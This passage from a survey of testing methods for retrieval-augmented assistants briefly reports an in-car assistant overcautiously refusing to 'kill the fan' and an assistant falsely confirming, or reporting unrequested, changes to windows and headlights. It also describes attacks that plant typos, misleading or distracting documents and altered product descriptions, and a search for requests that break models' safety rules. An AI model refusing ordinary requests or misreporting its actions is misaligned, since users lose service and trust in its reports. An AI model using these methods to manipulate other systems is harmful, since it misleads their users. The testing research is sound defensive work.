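Checking that rewrites are similar to the original question catches only some of those that change its answer. Cao and colleagues discarded rewrites whose embeddings were too far from the original's, and people who checked 250 of the rest found that 94.67% still had the same answer. But a sentence can lose a word that determines the answer, such as "opened", and still be very similar to the original.

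The tester can instead have a second model list the conditions in each failing sentence without seeing the original features. If the list differs from those features, the program should score the answer again using the conditions in the sentence. A person should then check a sample of the remaining failures. A sample of all generated requests, like the one the BMW experts reviewed, contains too few failures to show how many failures are false.

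## How can a search vary the documents the system reads?

A customer can ask a clear question and still get a wrong answer because the shop's pages have a problem. To find such failures, a search can keep the question fixed and mutate a document. The loop of seeds, scores and mutations stays the same, but a fair test is harder to build from a changed document than from a changed question. The retriever must still return the altered text, the text must affect the answer, and the tester must still know which answer is correct.

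### A misspelt, an outdated and an irrelevant passage

Suppose a typing error turns "headphones" in chunk 13 into "haedphones". Before the error, chunk 13 had a similarity of 0.81 to the question "Can I return opened headphones?", ahead of chunks 12, 57 and 31 with 0.78, 0.66 and 0.64. If the error lowers chunk 13 to 0.65, it is still among the three chunks the generator reads, so the generator sees the misspelt rule. If it lowers chunk 13 to 0.63, chunk 31 takes its place. The assistant may then give a wrong answer because the rule is missing, and the test doesn't show how the generator handles misspellings.

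An error such as "haedphones" probably won't affect a good generator's answer, so the search has to try another. The expected answer stays valid as long as a careful reader can still make out the rule. If an error changes "30 days" in chunk 12 to "80 days", the expected answer is no longer valid, because an assistant that promises 80 days has read the page correctly.

Suppose last year's hygiene rule, which accepted opened headphones within 14 days, is still in the collection alongside chunk 13. The two texts share most of their words, so the retriever probably returns both, and the old one can easily change the answer. The current rule gives the correct answer, but the assistant can tell which rule is current only if the text includes a date or some other sign. If the old rule has replaced the new one, no assistant could answer correctly, and the test would measure how well the shop maintains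 its pages.

A guide to cleaning headphones is irrelevant to returns, so the expected answer stays the same. With a similarity of 0.70, the guide would replace chunk 57 as the third result, and this question doesn't need chunk 57. Chunk 13 would still be in the prompt, so the guide could do harm only by distracting the generator. A passage on lithium batteries would be even less relevant, but the retriever would not return it. A search for distracting text therefore has to look for passages that are close to the subject of the question but don't help answer it.

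Under the labelling rules in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026), a document is also distracting if it contradicts the correct answer, which would include the outdated rule. A tester should count the two kinds of document separately, because the shop can delete an outdated rule but may have good reasons to keep a cleaning guide.

### GARAG: a genetic search for harmful typing errors

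*Typos that Broke the RAG's Back* (Cho, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early search over documents, the Genetic Attack on RAG (GARAG). It takes a document that helps the generator answer a question and makes many copies with different typos. It then applies crossover and mutation to the copies and selects the survivors with NSGA-II, as STELLAR does with requests.

Each copy receives two scores. The retriever's score compares the copy's relevance to the question with the original's. The generator's score compares the probability of the correct answer when the prompt contains the copy with the probability when it contains the original. A copy succeeds if it is more relevant than the original and makes the correct answer less probable.

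These invented figures show how the scores would work for chunk 13:

| Version of chunk 13 | Similarity to the question | Probability of the correct answer | Success for GARAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.81 | 0.90 | |
| Copy A | 0.70 | 0.50 | No |
| Copy B | 0.80 | 0.60 | No |
| Copy C | 0.82 | 0.80 | Yes |

No copy dominates another, so all three can survive and pass on their errors. Only copy C counts as a success, although the assistant would still usually answer correctly with it. Copy A would stay in the shop's top three and cause a wrong answer about half the time, but it does not count as a success. The shop would do better to require only that a copy stay in the top three, and then count the wrong answers.

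The experiments used three public question sets (Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SQuAD), two retrievers, and open language models from the Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral families. The search succeeded on roughly 70% of the questions, but that figure includes cases like copy C, so it is not the share of wrong answers. The language models were small and are now several generations old, so the rate is mainly of historical interest.

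Keeping separate scores for retrieval and generation is still useful. *Token-Level Precise Attack on RAG* (2025) describes a later attack search that also considers both stages. It scores each passage by its textual similarity to the question and by how likely a small open model is to answer wrongly after reading it. The small model stands in for the system under attack, which may not reveal its probabilities. A tester of a commercial model has the same problem, and can either use a stand-in or run each question several times.

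### Damaged documents and newer models

The closest later evidence on newer models comes from *RAGStress* (Yang, Ma and Du, 2026), which tested fixed defects rather than repeating the genetic search. Yang, Ma and Du turned 14,042 multiple-choice exam questions into short articles that state the answers. Claude 3 Haiku then wrote 12 damaged versions of each article, covering four kinds of damage at three levels of severity. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.1 8B, each answered 700 of the questions under 15 conditions, for a total of 52,500 answers.

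One kind of damage introduced errors in figures without changing the stated answer, and another replaced the useful content with filler on a related topic. The other two made the article state a wrong answer. These did much more harm: between 25% and 72% of the answers that had been correct with clean articles became wrong. Llama 3.1 8B scored 42.3% with no documents, 98.6% with clean ones and only 27% when a plausible wrong answer replaced the correct one in the articles.

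The numerical errors were not chosen for the harm they caused, so the experiment cannot show how many failures a search like GARAG would find today. But it suggests that someone testing the shop's assistant should look for outdated rules before misspelt ones.

In each damaged condition, the retriever could return only articles with the same kind and severity of damage. When these stated a wrong answer, a model could answer correctly only by contradicting them. That is a reasonable test for exam questions, which a model may be able to answer without the articles, but the shop's assistant is supposed to follow the shop's pages. A fairer test for the shop would include both the outdated rule and the current one. Yang and colleagues also tested a mixed collection, but its damaged articles outnumbered the clean ones by 12 to 1, a ratio few shops' pages would reach, and made up about 79% of the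 retrieved chunks.

### Searching for distracting text

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Focus*, describe a tree search that writes distracting context for multiple-choice questions. It works as follows:

1. For each wrong option, a language model adds text to the question that should tempt the model under test to choose that option.
2. A checker discards the result if the meaning of the question has changed or the text has become too long.
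3. The model under test answers the new version several times, and the program records the share of correct answers, *r*.
4. If *r* is zero, the program stores the version as a success. Otherwise the version joins a queue with the value exp(2/*r*)/depth, where depth is its level in the tree.
5. The program takes the version with the highest value from the queue and extends it in the same way.

The formula gives much higher values to versions that already cause errors. A version at depth 1 with *r* = 0.8 has a value of about 12. At depth 2, a version with *r* = 0.5 has a value of about 27, and one with *r* = 0.2 has a value of about 11,000. The program also abandons a branch if the model answers every new version in it correctly every time.

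On a sample of questions, the average accuracy of seven models fell from 84.3% to 32.3%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, falling from 87.9% to 49.5%, and GPT-4o-mini did worst, falling from 89.0% to 18.5%. When a language model added text in one attempt instead of searching, the average fell only to 77.4%. Making the questions longer without changing their meaning lowered the average to 75.7%, so length explains only a small part of the effect.

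The search makes many attempts and keeps those that work, so it would beat a single attempt even if earlier attempts didn't guide later ones. An ablation better shows how much the guidance added. For 59% of the questions, the full search found a version that the model always got wrong. It succeeded on 57% without the depth term and 53% without *r* in the formula. The guidance helped, but most of the successes apparently came from repeated attempts to make a wrong option look plausible.

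A classifier that predicted which questions would be easy to disrupt raised the success rate from 59% to 82% and cut the cost of each success by 22%. It did this by skipping questions that were likely to be hard to disrupt, so it helps testers collect failures efficiently, but they learn less about the questions it skips.

Telling the models to focus on the essential parts of the question changed accuracy by less than three percentage points. Training on examples of the failures helped more, raising the accuracy of one small model, Phi-3.5-mini, on disrupted questions from 19.5% to 68.0%. All the models date from 2024, and the distracting text was in the question, not in a retrieved document. To use the method on the shop's pages, a tester would have to add a score for retrieval, as in GARAG.

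More recent experiments have used irrelevant documents without searching for the most harmful ones. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that such documents lowered a new model's scores by 30% to 40% compared with no documents. Further training on examples with irrelevant context reduced the drop to 10%.

*URAG* (2026) describes a test that added ten random documents to the ten retrieved ones. Accuracy fell sharply for most systems on two of three datasets, but not on the third, which the underlying model already handled well. The model behind the shop's assistant doesn't already know the shop's own policy, so random documents could make its answers about that policy less accurate.

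Irrelevant documents can also make a system refuse to answer. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) reports that a generator instructed to answer only from its context declined to answer in all 147 runs when it received three true but off-topic passages. Without passages, and with a different instruction, it answered 83.7% of the questions correctly. Whether these refusals are failures depends on the requirement, as with RAGProbe's unanswerable questions, and the shop would count them as passes.

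### RARE: changes fixed in advance

*RARE* (Zeng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) applies the same document changes to every question. One change removes the answer from the relevant passage. Another uses a language model to translate the passage into a different language and back, which changes the wording but should preserve the answer. A separate test uses the passages that three real retrievers return. The experiments covered nine models and 6,000 questions about company filings, economic surveys and reports on housing programmes.

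Their definition of robust behaviour depends on what the model knows. If the model can answer a question without documents, it must also answer correctly when given any document, even one that lacks the answer. If it can't, it must answer correctly when the document contains the answer and otherwise say that the information is missing. Under this definition, a model fails if it knows an answer but refuses to give it without a source, even though the shop wants it to refuse in that case.

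Scores for altered documents ranged from 0.363 for GPT-4.1-nano to 0.506 for Llama 3.1 70B, where 1 is perfect. Scores for altered questions with the original passage were higher, from 0.549 to 0.645. Zeng and colleagues call documents the consistent weak point, and seven of the nine models did score lowest on altered documents. The other two, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini, scored even lower with the passages from real retrievers.

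The document score also combines answering from a reworded passage with responding correctly when the passage lacks the answer, which may require a refusal. GPT-4.1 scored 0.438 on documents and 0.645 on altered questions. If the document score weights both tasks equally, and GPT-4.1 handled reworded passages about as well as altered questions, it behaved as required in about 23% of the cases where the answer was missing. Separate scores for the two tasks would show whether this estimate is right.

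Fixed changes to documents, like fixed changes to questions, are easy to repeat, but they cannot be adjusted when one almost causes a failure. If back-translating chunk 13 makes the assistant's answer about the exception for defects less definite, RARE records the result and continues to the next test, whereas a search would try other wordings of the exception.

### How much altered text reaches the generator?

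The altered passages in RARE and the added text in *Breaking Focus* go directly into the prompt. In a working system, a document first goes through other stages, including chunking and retrieval. *Confundo* (2026) points out that many tests of attacks use very short documents, so the results do not show what happens when the system splits longer ones. A split could separate a misleading sentence from the words that would have made the retriever return it.

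In May 2026, Yin, Wang and colleagues measured how much altered text survives retrieval and re-ranking (*Can It Reach the Generator?*). They used a product-search system built on Amazon data and tested seven published methods of altering a product's description so that a language model recommends it. A retriever selected ten products, and a re-ranker passed five of them to the generator, which recommended three. They applied each method to 800 targets.

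The table shows the results for the 400 targets that ranked tenth before the alteration, averaged over a keyword retriever and an embedding retriever. In the last column, the altered product was always among the ten that went to the re-ranker.

| Kind of altered text | Among the ten retrieved | Among the five passed on | Recommended | Recommended if retrieval is guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
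| Text refined by a language model (three methods) | 91.8% | 57.3% | 46.8% | 53.8% |
| A fixed instruction (one method) | 59.3% | 20.5% | 14.8% | 43.5% |
| Strings optimised against the model (three methods) | 74.9% | 3.7% | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| All seven methods | 79.9% | 29.0% | 22.7% | 30.0% |

Guaranteeing retrieval raised the average success rate from 22.7% to 30.0%. The effect was greatest for the fixed instruction, because the added text made the product a poorer match for the customer's query. The optimised strings hardly worked even when retrieval was guaranteed, so the retriever did little to stop them. One of the three methods that used a language model did slightly better in the full system, because its text matched the queries closely and the retriever was more likely to select it.

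Leaving a stage out of a test can also make altered text look less harmful than it is. In a separate comparison, Yin and colleagues found that adding the re-ranker raised the average success rate by 16.5 percentage points, because it moved altered products up the list before the generator read them. Passing on only the top five then lowered the rate by 4.6 points. These figures may not apply to other systems, since the experiment covered only product search and used one model, Qwen3-8B, as both re-ranker and generator.

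For the shop, a test that places altered text directly in the prompt can overstate or understate the problem, depending on whether that text contains the answer. Suppose a misleading advice page causes a wrong answer 40% of the time when it is in the prompt, but the retriever returns it for only 30% of the relevant questions. If the page does no harm otherwise, it causes wrong answers to 12% of those questions, so the test overstates the problem by a factor of more than three.

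Now suppose a misspelling in chunk 13 keeps the chunk out of the prompt for 20% of the questions, but causes a wrong answer only 5% of the time when the generator reads the chunk. If the assistant always fails without the rule, it fails on 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 100% = 24% of the questions. A test that places the chunk directly in the prompt misses most of these failures.

### Accidental defects and planted text

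Accidental defects occur when staff mistype a number, a scanner misreads a page, or an old policy stays online after the shop has replaced it. The shop can estimate how common these defects are by checking a random sample of its pages, and weight the test results accordingly.

A search for typing errors can make accidental errors look more dangerous than they are, because it chooses the most harmful ones. Suppose a failure requires errors in three particular words of chunk 13, and staff mistype one word in 200. If the errors are independent, the probability of all three is one in eight million. A single forgotten page with last year's rule is far more likely, and a search may find it with much less effort. The tester should record how many changes each failure needed and whether one person could plausibly have made them by accident.

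How often planted text appears depends on who can add documents and what they stand to gain. An outsider may find it hard to change the shop's policy pages but easy to write a product review. An adversary can also rewrite a text until it works, as the search in AGENTVIGIL did for text that AI agents read, so a low rate in past records is weak evidence of safety.

*The RAG Paradox* (2025) shows how much planted text can reduce accuracy when no other source covers a subject. In the experiment, ChatGPT and Perplexity at first used web pages about fictional people to answer questions correctly. After the researchers published misleading documents about the same people, both systems retrieved those documents in nearly all responses. Accuracy fell by 95% for ChatGPT and 65% for Perplexity. A planted review in the shop's collection would have to compete with chunk 13, so these figures are weak evidence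 about questions that an official page already answers.

A filter's usefulness also depends on how common planted text is. Yin and colleagues trained a small model to detect altered product descriptions. About 3% of its alarms were false when half the descriptions were altered, compared with about 29% when about one in ten was altered. If the filter were equally accurate in a collection where one description in 1,000 was altered, more than 95% of its alarms would be false.

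## How can a search find different failures and not one failure many times?

A search that scores inputs only by how badly the system answers them can keep finding the same failure, because the score doesn't reward finding a different one. Suppose the assistant promises refunds for opened headphones because last year's hygiene rule is still among the shop's pages, and a search discovers this failure after 100 tests. Paraphrases of the failing question fail 80% of the time, and questions on other subjects fail 2% of the time. If the search uses its remaining 900 tests on paraphrases, it returns about 720 failures, all of which would be fixed by deleting the old page. If it uses them on other subjects, it returns about 18 failures, but this list is probably more useful to the shop because the failures may have several causes.

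For the same reason, Kim and colleagues warn that counting every failing test overstates how effective the testing was. Removing near-duplicates helps, but it doesn't remove every repeat of the same failure. STELLAR discards any question whose embedding has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with another's, but "Is it too late to send back a headset once the seal is broken?" could pass that filter and still fail because of the old page. The search itself therefore has to be designed to look for other failures.

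### Keeping the worst answer in each cell

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe a method called MAP-Elites, which they designed to find, for example, the fastest robot for every combination of height and weight. A tester can use it to find the input that the system handles worst for every combination of chosen properties, known as descriptors. It works as follows:

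1. The tester chooses the descriptors and divides each into a few ranges or types. Every combination of these is a cell.
2. The program runs some random inputs and puts each one in its cell. If several belong in the same cell, it keeps only the one with the worst answer.
3. It picks an occupied cell at random and mutates the input stored there.
4. It runs the new input and works out which cell it belongs in, which may differ from its parent's.
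5. If that cell is empty, or if the new answer is worse than the stored one, the new input takes the cell. Otherwise the program discards it.
6. The program repeats steps 3 to 5 until the budget runs out.

For the shop, let one descriptor be the type of question and the other the condition of the documents, with three types of each. The score is the number of wrong answers in ten runs, and a cell counts as failing if its stored question gets at least five. After some time the archive might look like this (all the numbers are invented):

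| | Current pages only | Last year's rule added | Cleaning guide added |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct question | "Can I return opened headphones?" 0 of 10 | "Can I return headphones I opened last week?" 7 of 10 | "I've cleaned my opened headphones. Can I return them?" 1 of 10 |
| Two questions at once | "I'm sending back the headphones I opened. Who pays the postage, and when do I get my refund?" 6 of 10 | "Can I return my opened headphones, and who pays the postage?" 9 of 10 | No test yet |
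| False assumption | "Since you take back opened headphones, where do I send mine?" 2 of 10 | "I have 14 days to return opened headphones, right?" 8 of 10 | "You take headphones back if I clean them, so where do I send mine?" 3 of 10 |

The program could have produced the question with nine wrong answers by taking the one above it, "Can I return headphones I opened last week?", and adding a question about postage. The result would contain two questions, so it would compete in the cell below, where it would replace a stored question with four wrong answers. A paraphrase that also gets nine wrong answers would not replace it. The question with six wrong answers stays, although all three in the middle column got more, because it competes only within its own cell.

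The archive also keeps passing questions, and the program mutates them as often as failing ones because they can lead to failures elsewhere. In an experiment with small neural networks, Mouret and Clune found that most stored solutions had a parent from a nearby cell, but the longer family lines of four solutions often crossed distant parts of the map. MAP-Elites also filled the most cells. Random sampling came second, ahead of an evolutionary search that only maximised performance, probably because that search kept producing offspring from its best solutions so far. Mouret and Clune describe the paper as a preliminary draft.

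A grid has to stay small. If the shop can generate 1,000 answers and runs each question ten times, it can test 100 questions, or about 11 per cell in a nine-cell grid. Five descriptors with three types each would make 243 cells, and most would stay empty.

Keeping the worst answer also favours questions that did badly by chance. Suppose a cell receives 11 questions and the assistant answers each of them wrongly 20% of the time. If each question is run ten times, there is about a 31% chance that at least one gets five or more wrong answers. The cell then counts as failing, even though every question's true failure rate is below the 50% threshold. Running the stored questions again at the end of the search would reveal most of these cases.

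### Distance from an archive of failures

STELLAR-D does not need a grid. It rewards questions for being far from the failures that the search has already found. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* describes three additions to STELLAR's search over feature lists:

- **An archive.** A failing question enters the archive if its embedding is more than 0.2 away from that of every failure stored there. Closer ones still count as failures but stay out of the archive.
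- **A further objective.** Each new question receives a score for its distance from the nearest failure in the archive. NSGA-II, the selection algorithm, now prefers poor answers and large distances.
- **Repopulation.** The program regularly replaces some of the non-failing questions in the population with new ones. STELLAR-D draws these at random. A variant called STELLAR-DS uses greedy sampling, which means that it draws several candidates for each free place and takes the one farthest from the archive.

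Suppose the shop's archive contains "I've opened my headphones. Can I still get a refund?" A new paraphrase of that question is at distance 0.1 from it, and "How should I pack a battery?" is at distance 0.7. If the assistant answers both new questions equally badly, the battery question dominates the paraphrase because it is farther from the archived question.

Adaptive random testing also favours distant candidates, but it measures distance from all earlier tests, whereas STELLAR-DS measures it only from failures. STELLAR-DS therefore still counts a subject as new after testing it many times without finding a failure.

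The distance objective probably also reduces the total number of failures the search finds. The question farthest from the archive survives even if the assistant answers it perfectly, because no other question scores higher on distance. Unusual questions that pass therefore take up part of a population of only 20.

### More failures or more kinds of failure?

The experiments covered five systems. Two were the open-source and industrial navigation assistants from the STELLAR tests, and two controlled car functions such as windows and heating. The fifth was a plain language model that received harmful requests. The researchers paired these systems with eight language models to make 18 configurations, and ran every method six times on each, for two hours per run. They report more than a million tests in total. The 576 runs in this design would give about half that number at their figure of about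 900 tests per run, so the total may include preliminary experiments.

To compare variety, the researchers pooled the failures of all methods and converted each question and its answer into an embedding. A clustering program then grouped similar failures. From each method's failures they drew random samples of equal size, as large as the smallest number that any method had found in that configuration, and calculated the share of clusters that each sample reached. These are the navigation results, averaged over three language models per system:

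| Method | Failures per run, open source | Clusters reached, open source | Failures per run, industrial | Clusters reached, industrial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STELLAR | 136 | 75% | 196 | 94% |
| STELLAR-D | 89 | 84% | 143 | 98% |
| STELLAR-DS | 91 | 86% | 147 | 99% |
| Combinatorial | 48 | 85% | 122 | 94% |
| Random | 50 | 82% | 125 | 94% |

STELLAR-DS found a third fewer failures than STELLAR on the open-source system and a quarter fewer on the industrial one, but its samples covered more of the clusters, by 11 percentage points on the open-source system and 5 on the industrial one. The drops in failures found are considerable, and most of the differences on the open-source system were statistically significant, although the researchers conclude that the diversified search detects failures at a comparable rate.

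Across all five systems, samples from STELLAR-DS and from random search both reached 78% of the clusters on average, compared with 72% for STELLAR. Random search reached more clusters than any of the guided searches on harmful requests (65%, against at most 60%) and on the open-source car controls (54%, against at most 50%). The advantage of STELLAR-DS over random search is therefore that it can find more failures without being less varied. It found 1.8 times as many on the open-source navigation system. On the industrial navigation system it found 1.2 times as many, but the difference was not statistically significant. On the industrial car controls with GPT-5, it found slightly fewer than random search.

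Trying many combinations of features does not guarantee variety either. On the open-source car controls, the combinatorial method found 57 failures per run and random search found 25, but the combinatorial samples reached 28% of the clusters, about half as many as random search reached.

Comparing samples of equal size keeps a search from looking more varied merely because it found more failures, but it also hides some of what a productive search found. Suppose there are ten clusters of failures. One search finds 200 failures, with 80 in each of two clusters and five in each of the other eight. Another finds 50, with five in each cluster. Both searches reach all ten clusters, but a random sample of 50 failures from the first reaches only about eight. The second search is therefore better for a team that can read only 50 reports, though a team with a program that sorts all 200 loses nothing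 by using the first.

The researchers also measured how evenly the sampled failures were spread, using normalised entropy. If *p*ᵢ is the share of failures in cluster *i* and there are *K* clusters, this is

−(Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ) / ln *K*.

Entropy is 1 when every cluster has the same share and 0 when one cluster has everything. In the example, it is 1 for the second search and about 0.64 for the first. In the experiments, it averaged 0.89 for both STELLAR-DS and random search and 0.85 for STELLAR, so STELLAR was only slightly more concentrated. Entropy is easier to use for judging a finished search than for guiding one. Kim and colleagues decided against using it to choose questions because it does not identify which chunks remain untested and can rise or fall as tests are added.

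### Visited cells and failing cells

Coverage of a grid can mean the share of cells that contain a question (visit coverage) or the share that contain a failing question (failure coverage). In the shop's archive, eight of the nine cells contain a question and four contain a failing one, so visit coverage is 89% and failure coverage is 44%. If the shop published only "89% coverage", some readers would think the tests were thorough, and others would think the assistant failed in almost every cell.

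Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold of Failure*, used MAP-Elites to look for requests that make language models break their safety rules, with no retrieval involved. They sorted the requests into a grid of 625 cells by how indirect each request was and how much authority it claimed. Judge models scored the answers from 0 (harmless) to 1, and a cell counted as failing if its most harmful answer scored above 0.5.

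| Model | Cells visited | Cells failing | Visit coverage | Failure coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 452 | 0 | 72% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 394 | 370 | 63% | 59% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 | 146 | 36% | 23% |

The search found no failure in GPT-5-Mini, but it found failures in 94% of the cells it visited in Llama-3-8B, where the average score was 0.93. The two models would look similar if compared by visit coverage alone.

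Failure coverage alone would be misleading for GPT-OSS-20B. The reported figure is 23%, but the search left 398 cells unfilled. The true figure could be anywhere from 23%, if the model is safe in all of those cells, to 87%, if it fails in all of them. Conclusions about unvisited cells depend on further assumptions.

Ranking search methods by the share of cells they visit can also give a different order from ranking them by the number of failing cells they find. On GPT-OSS-20B, a rival method called PAIR visited 63% of the cells and found 73 failing ones, while MAP-Elites visited 36% and found 146. A tester who compared the methods by cells visited would choose PAIR, even though it found half as many failing cells.

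*Diverse Prompts* (Santos, Julia and Nascimento, 2025) compared MAP-Elites with random sampling in a search for good prompts, using seven reasoning tasks, four small language models and a grid of 25 cells. On a logical deduction task, MAP-Elites visited 84% to 100% of the cells and random sampling 60% to 72%. But for all four models, both methods found prompts with more than 55% correct answers in exactly 20% of the cells, so visiting more cells did not produce good prompts in more of them. Over all tasks, MAP-Elites filled more than 60% of the grid with such prompts in 21 of 28 comparisons, and random sampling did so in six. The differences between the methods were statistically significant in only seven of the 28.

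The cut-off for a failure matters as much as the number of visits. No answer from GPT-5-Mini scored above 0.5, but the average over the visited cells was 0.47. With a cut-off of 0.4, at least 70% of those cells would count as failing. All four methods tested on this model peaked at exactly 0.50, which suggests a limit in the scoring rule. The published settings seem to give equal weight to the judges' votes and their average probabilities. If so, an answer that neither judge votes unsafe cannot score above 0.5, and the average of 0.47 does not mean that the model came close to failing.

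The published settings also include a minimum score of 0.05 for filling an empty cell. This probably means that a cell with only harmless answers counts as unvisited, so the visit coverage of a safe model would be too low. That would help explain why visit coverage differed so much between models even though a cell's position depends only on the request. A tester should count a cell as visited once a test has run there, whatever the result, and report how many tests each cell received.

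Both kinds of coverage can vary greatly from run to run. In three shorter searches on Llama 4 Maverick, visit coverage averaged 24% with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and the number of failing cells averaged 128 with a standard deviation of 84.

### Who decides what counts as different?

Every stored question in the shop's grid is about headphones. If the tester changes the grid's columns from the condition of the documents to the product (headphones, cosmetics or swimwear), all eight questions fall into one column. Visit coverage drops from 89% to 33% although the tests have not changed. The shop also learns that it has no tests on cosmetics or swimwear, which it could not see from the first grid.

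Failing cells, like failure regions, can share a cause. Deleting last year's rule would probably fix all three failures in the middle column, so the four failing cells probably have only two causes.

Mouret and Clune point out that a cell may be empty because the search failed to produce an input for it or because no such input exists. They divide the number of filled cells by the number that can be filled, so impossible cells don't lower the search's score, but the tester has to know which cells are impossible. In the shop, the only empty cell can clearly be filled, so the tester could write a question for it by hand.

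Choosing good descriptors takes expert work. Zohdinasab (2024), in *Exposing and Explaining Misbehaviours of Deep Learning Systems*, built such maps for systems that recognise handwritten digits and drive cars. Experts had to agree on the relevant properties and then find a way to measure each one. A later tool, DeepTheia, extracts descriptors automatically from what a neural network has learnt about the images. People who examined the resulting cells found that the images in each belonged together, but they still had to work out what the images had in common. Zohdinasab also built a tool that searches for more failures with properties the tester specifies. A tester could use this approach after a broad search to find out how far a newly discovered failure extends.

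Clustering still requires someone to decide which failures count as different, but only after the search. The STELLAR-D researchers chose the number of clusters that gave the highest silhouette score, which measures how much closer each failure is to its own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. They rejected another clustering method because it classified a large share of the failures as noise. Their method produced few clusters, at most about 25 with GPT-4o on the open-source navigation system. This limit follows because random search found about 22 failures per run there, so the equal-sized samples were no larger than that on average, yet the samples from STELLAR-DS reached 88% of the clusters.

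Because the clusters depend on embeddings, they can also separate failures that have the same cause but different subjects. The comparison favors the diversified searches, because they spread out their questions by embedding distance and the evaluation also uses embeddings to measure variety. Even with this advantage, they only tied with random search.

To get closer to the causes of failures in the industrial car controls with GPT-5, the researchers had a language model summarise each potential failure. The clustering program then grouped the summaries together with the questions and answers. An expert from BMW reviewed 20 tests per cluster and recommended merging related clusters, which left six types of failure. The most common was ignoring part of a request. In a rarer one, the assistant refused to "kill the fan", probably because it mistook the slang for a threat.

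Even an expert's failure types can overlap. One of the six is making a change the driver did not ask for. In the published example, a driver asks for three changes to the heating and climate control, and the assistant also reports closing the windows and switching off the headlights. The example for another type, falsely confirming a change, has an identical answer. Its request is also the same, except for an extra sentence in which the driver complains that the windows are wide open and the headlights are blaring, and tells the assistant to get it done. If both examples come from the same conversation, the driver did ask for the windows to be closed, and the first example does not show an unrequested change.

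## How reliable is the verdict that an answer is wrong?

A careful reader can notice a doubtful verdict like the one about the car windows, but nobody reads every answer in a search with thousands of tests, so most verdicts come from a program called an oracle. The oracle can raise a false alarm by failing a good answer, or miss a failure by passing a bad one.

### What the oracle compares with the answer

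Some oracles use a reference answer that a person or a language model wrote in advance. This works well for questions with one short answer, such as "30 days", but badly for questions with several good answers. One question from Maiztegui and colleagues asks for "a key recommendation" for making models of armed conflict more useful. The reference answer is to predict shifts in a conflict, using flexible and combined models. The system recommended flexible models that do not assume a theory of what causes conflict. The document recommends this in the same words, but the answer counted as a failure.

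A program can also compare the returned data with the request and a database, as STELLAR's match score does. This needs no judgement about language, but it checks only the data, not the assistant's text. Suppose the in-car assistant finds the right Thai restaurant but tells the driver that it is open until midnight, when it closes at ten. The test passes because the restaurant matches the request and the judge that grades the text does not check accuracy.

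A judge model can recognise that two differently worded answers mean the same thing. RAG-TESTER's judge compares each answer with the reference and grades it 1, 0.5 or 0 on faithfulness, relevance, completeness, clarity and expected keywords. The answer fails if the average is below 0.5 or if faithfulness is 0. Suppose the shop's assistant says that customers cannot return opened headphones and leaves out the exception for defects. If the judge gives it 0 for completeness, 0.5 for keywords and 1 for the rest, the average is 0.7 and the answer passes, even though it could lead a customer with defective headphones to miss out on a refund.

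*RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter procedure that splits each answer into separate claims. A judge model checks every claim against a few sentences of the retrieved text at a time, and then against all of it. One contradicted or unsupported claim is enough for the answer to fail. For example, an answer that promises free return postage fails because chunk 57 contradicts it. But if chunk 13 is missing from the prompt and the assistant says that customers can return opened headphones within 30 days, the answer passes because chunk 12 appears to support it. An oracle that checks answers only against the retrieved text cannot detect that the retriever missed the decisive passage.

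### Metamorphic tests

A metamorphic test needs no reference answer because it checks whether the system's answers to related inputs are related as they should be. If the shop adds a line about its history to the returns page, the answer about opened headphones should stay the same. If the shop changes the deadline in chunk 12 from 30 days to 14, the answer about the deadline should change.

*Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) uses such tests to look for bias, including bias from the retriever. In the shop, two customers who ask the same question but mention different nationalities should get the same answer. MetaRAG (2025) changes facts in an answer and checks whether the retrieved text supports the altered versions, as Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026) explain in *When Knowledge Changes*. If the assistant says that refunds take five working days, the text should not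 support an altered claim that they take ten. Like RT4CHART, MetaRAG checks answers only against the retrieved text.

Kim and colleagues, who also proposed chunk coverage, instead change the documents, the retrieved text or the retrieval settings. Their 11 kinds of change include typos, irrelevant sentences, contradictory statements and shifted chunk boundaries. They took 300 questions from each of five datasets, four of them financial and one about invented people and places, and ran 28,500 tests. GPT-5-mini wrote the answers and judged whether each change had left the necessary evidence intact. When answers were in words, it also judged whether the old and new versions meant the same thing. Between 4.9% and 10.2% of the tests violated the expected relation, depending on the dataset and on whether the change came before or after retrieval. Contradictory statements caused the most violations,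 up to 27.6%.

Metamorphic tests miss consistent errors. If the assistant wrongly promises refunds for opened headphones both before and after the shop adds the line about its history, the test passes. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping only questions that the system had answered correctly in all ten trials. To check those answers, they needed the reference answers that a metamorphic test is meant to replace.

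The expected relation can also be wrong. One question asked for "a significant obstacle" in a runner's marathon training. The system first named an ankle sprain, but after the chunk boundaries shifted, it named combining training with a full-time job. Kim and colleagues count this as a fault, but the runner may well have faced both obstacles. The right relation is even harder to specify for contradictions. In one published example, the system kept its original answer after a contradictory statement was inserted into the prompt, and in another it adopted the inserted statement. The paper presents both as faults. If last year's hygiene rule reappears on the shop's pages, the assistant should keep its answer, so a test that expects a change would raise a false alarm.

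### What the accuracy figures measure

Precision is the share of reported failures that are real, and recall is the share of real failures that the oracle reports. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Oracle | Result | Compared with | Size of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAG-TESTER's judge | Precision 80.6% | Majority vote of four larger language models | 382 reported failures |
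| STELLAR's navigation judge | F1 0.71 | Majority vote of ten people | 30 answers |
| RT4CHART | Precision 84.5%, recall 71.8%, F1 0.78 | Human labels | 408 answers |
| Metamorphic tests, answers in words | Precision 96.3%, recall 89.4%, F1 0.93 | Reference answers, with a judge model | 5,700 tests |

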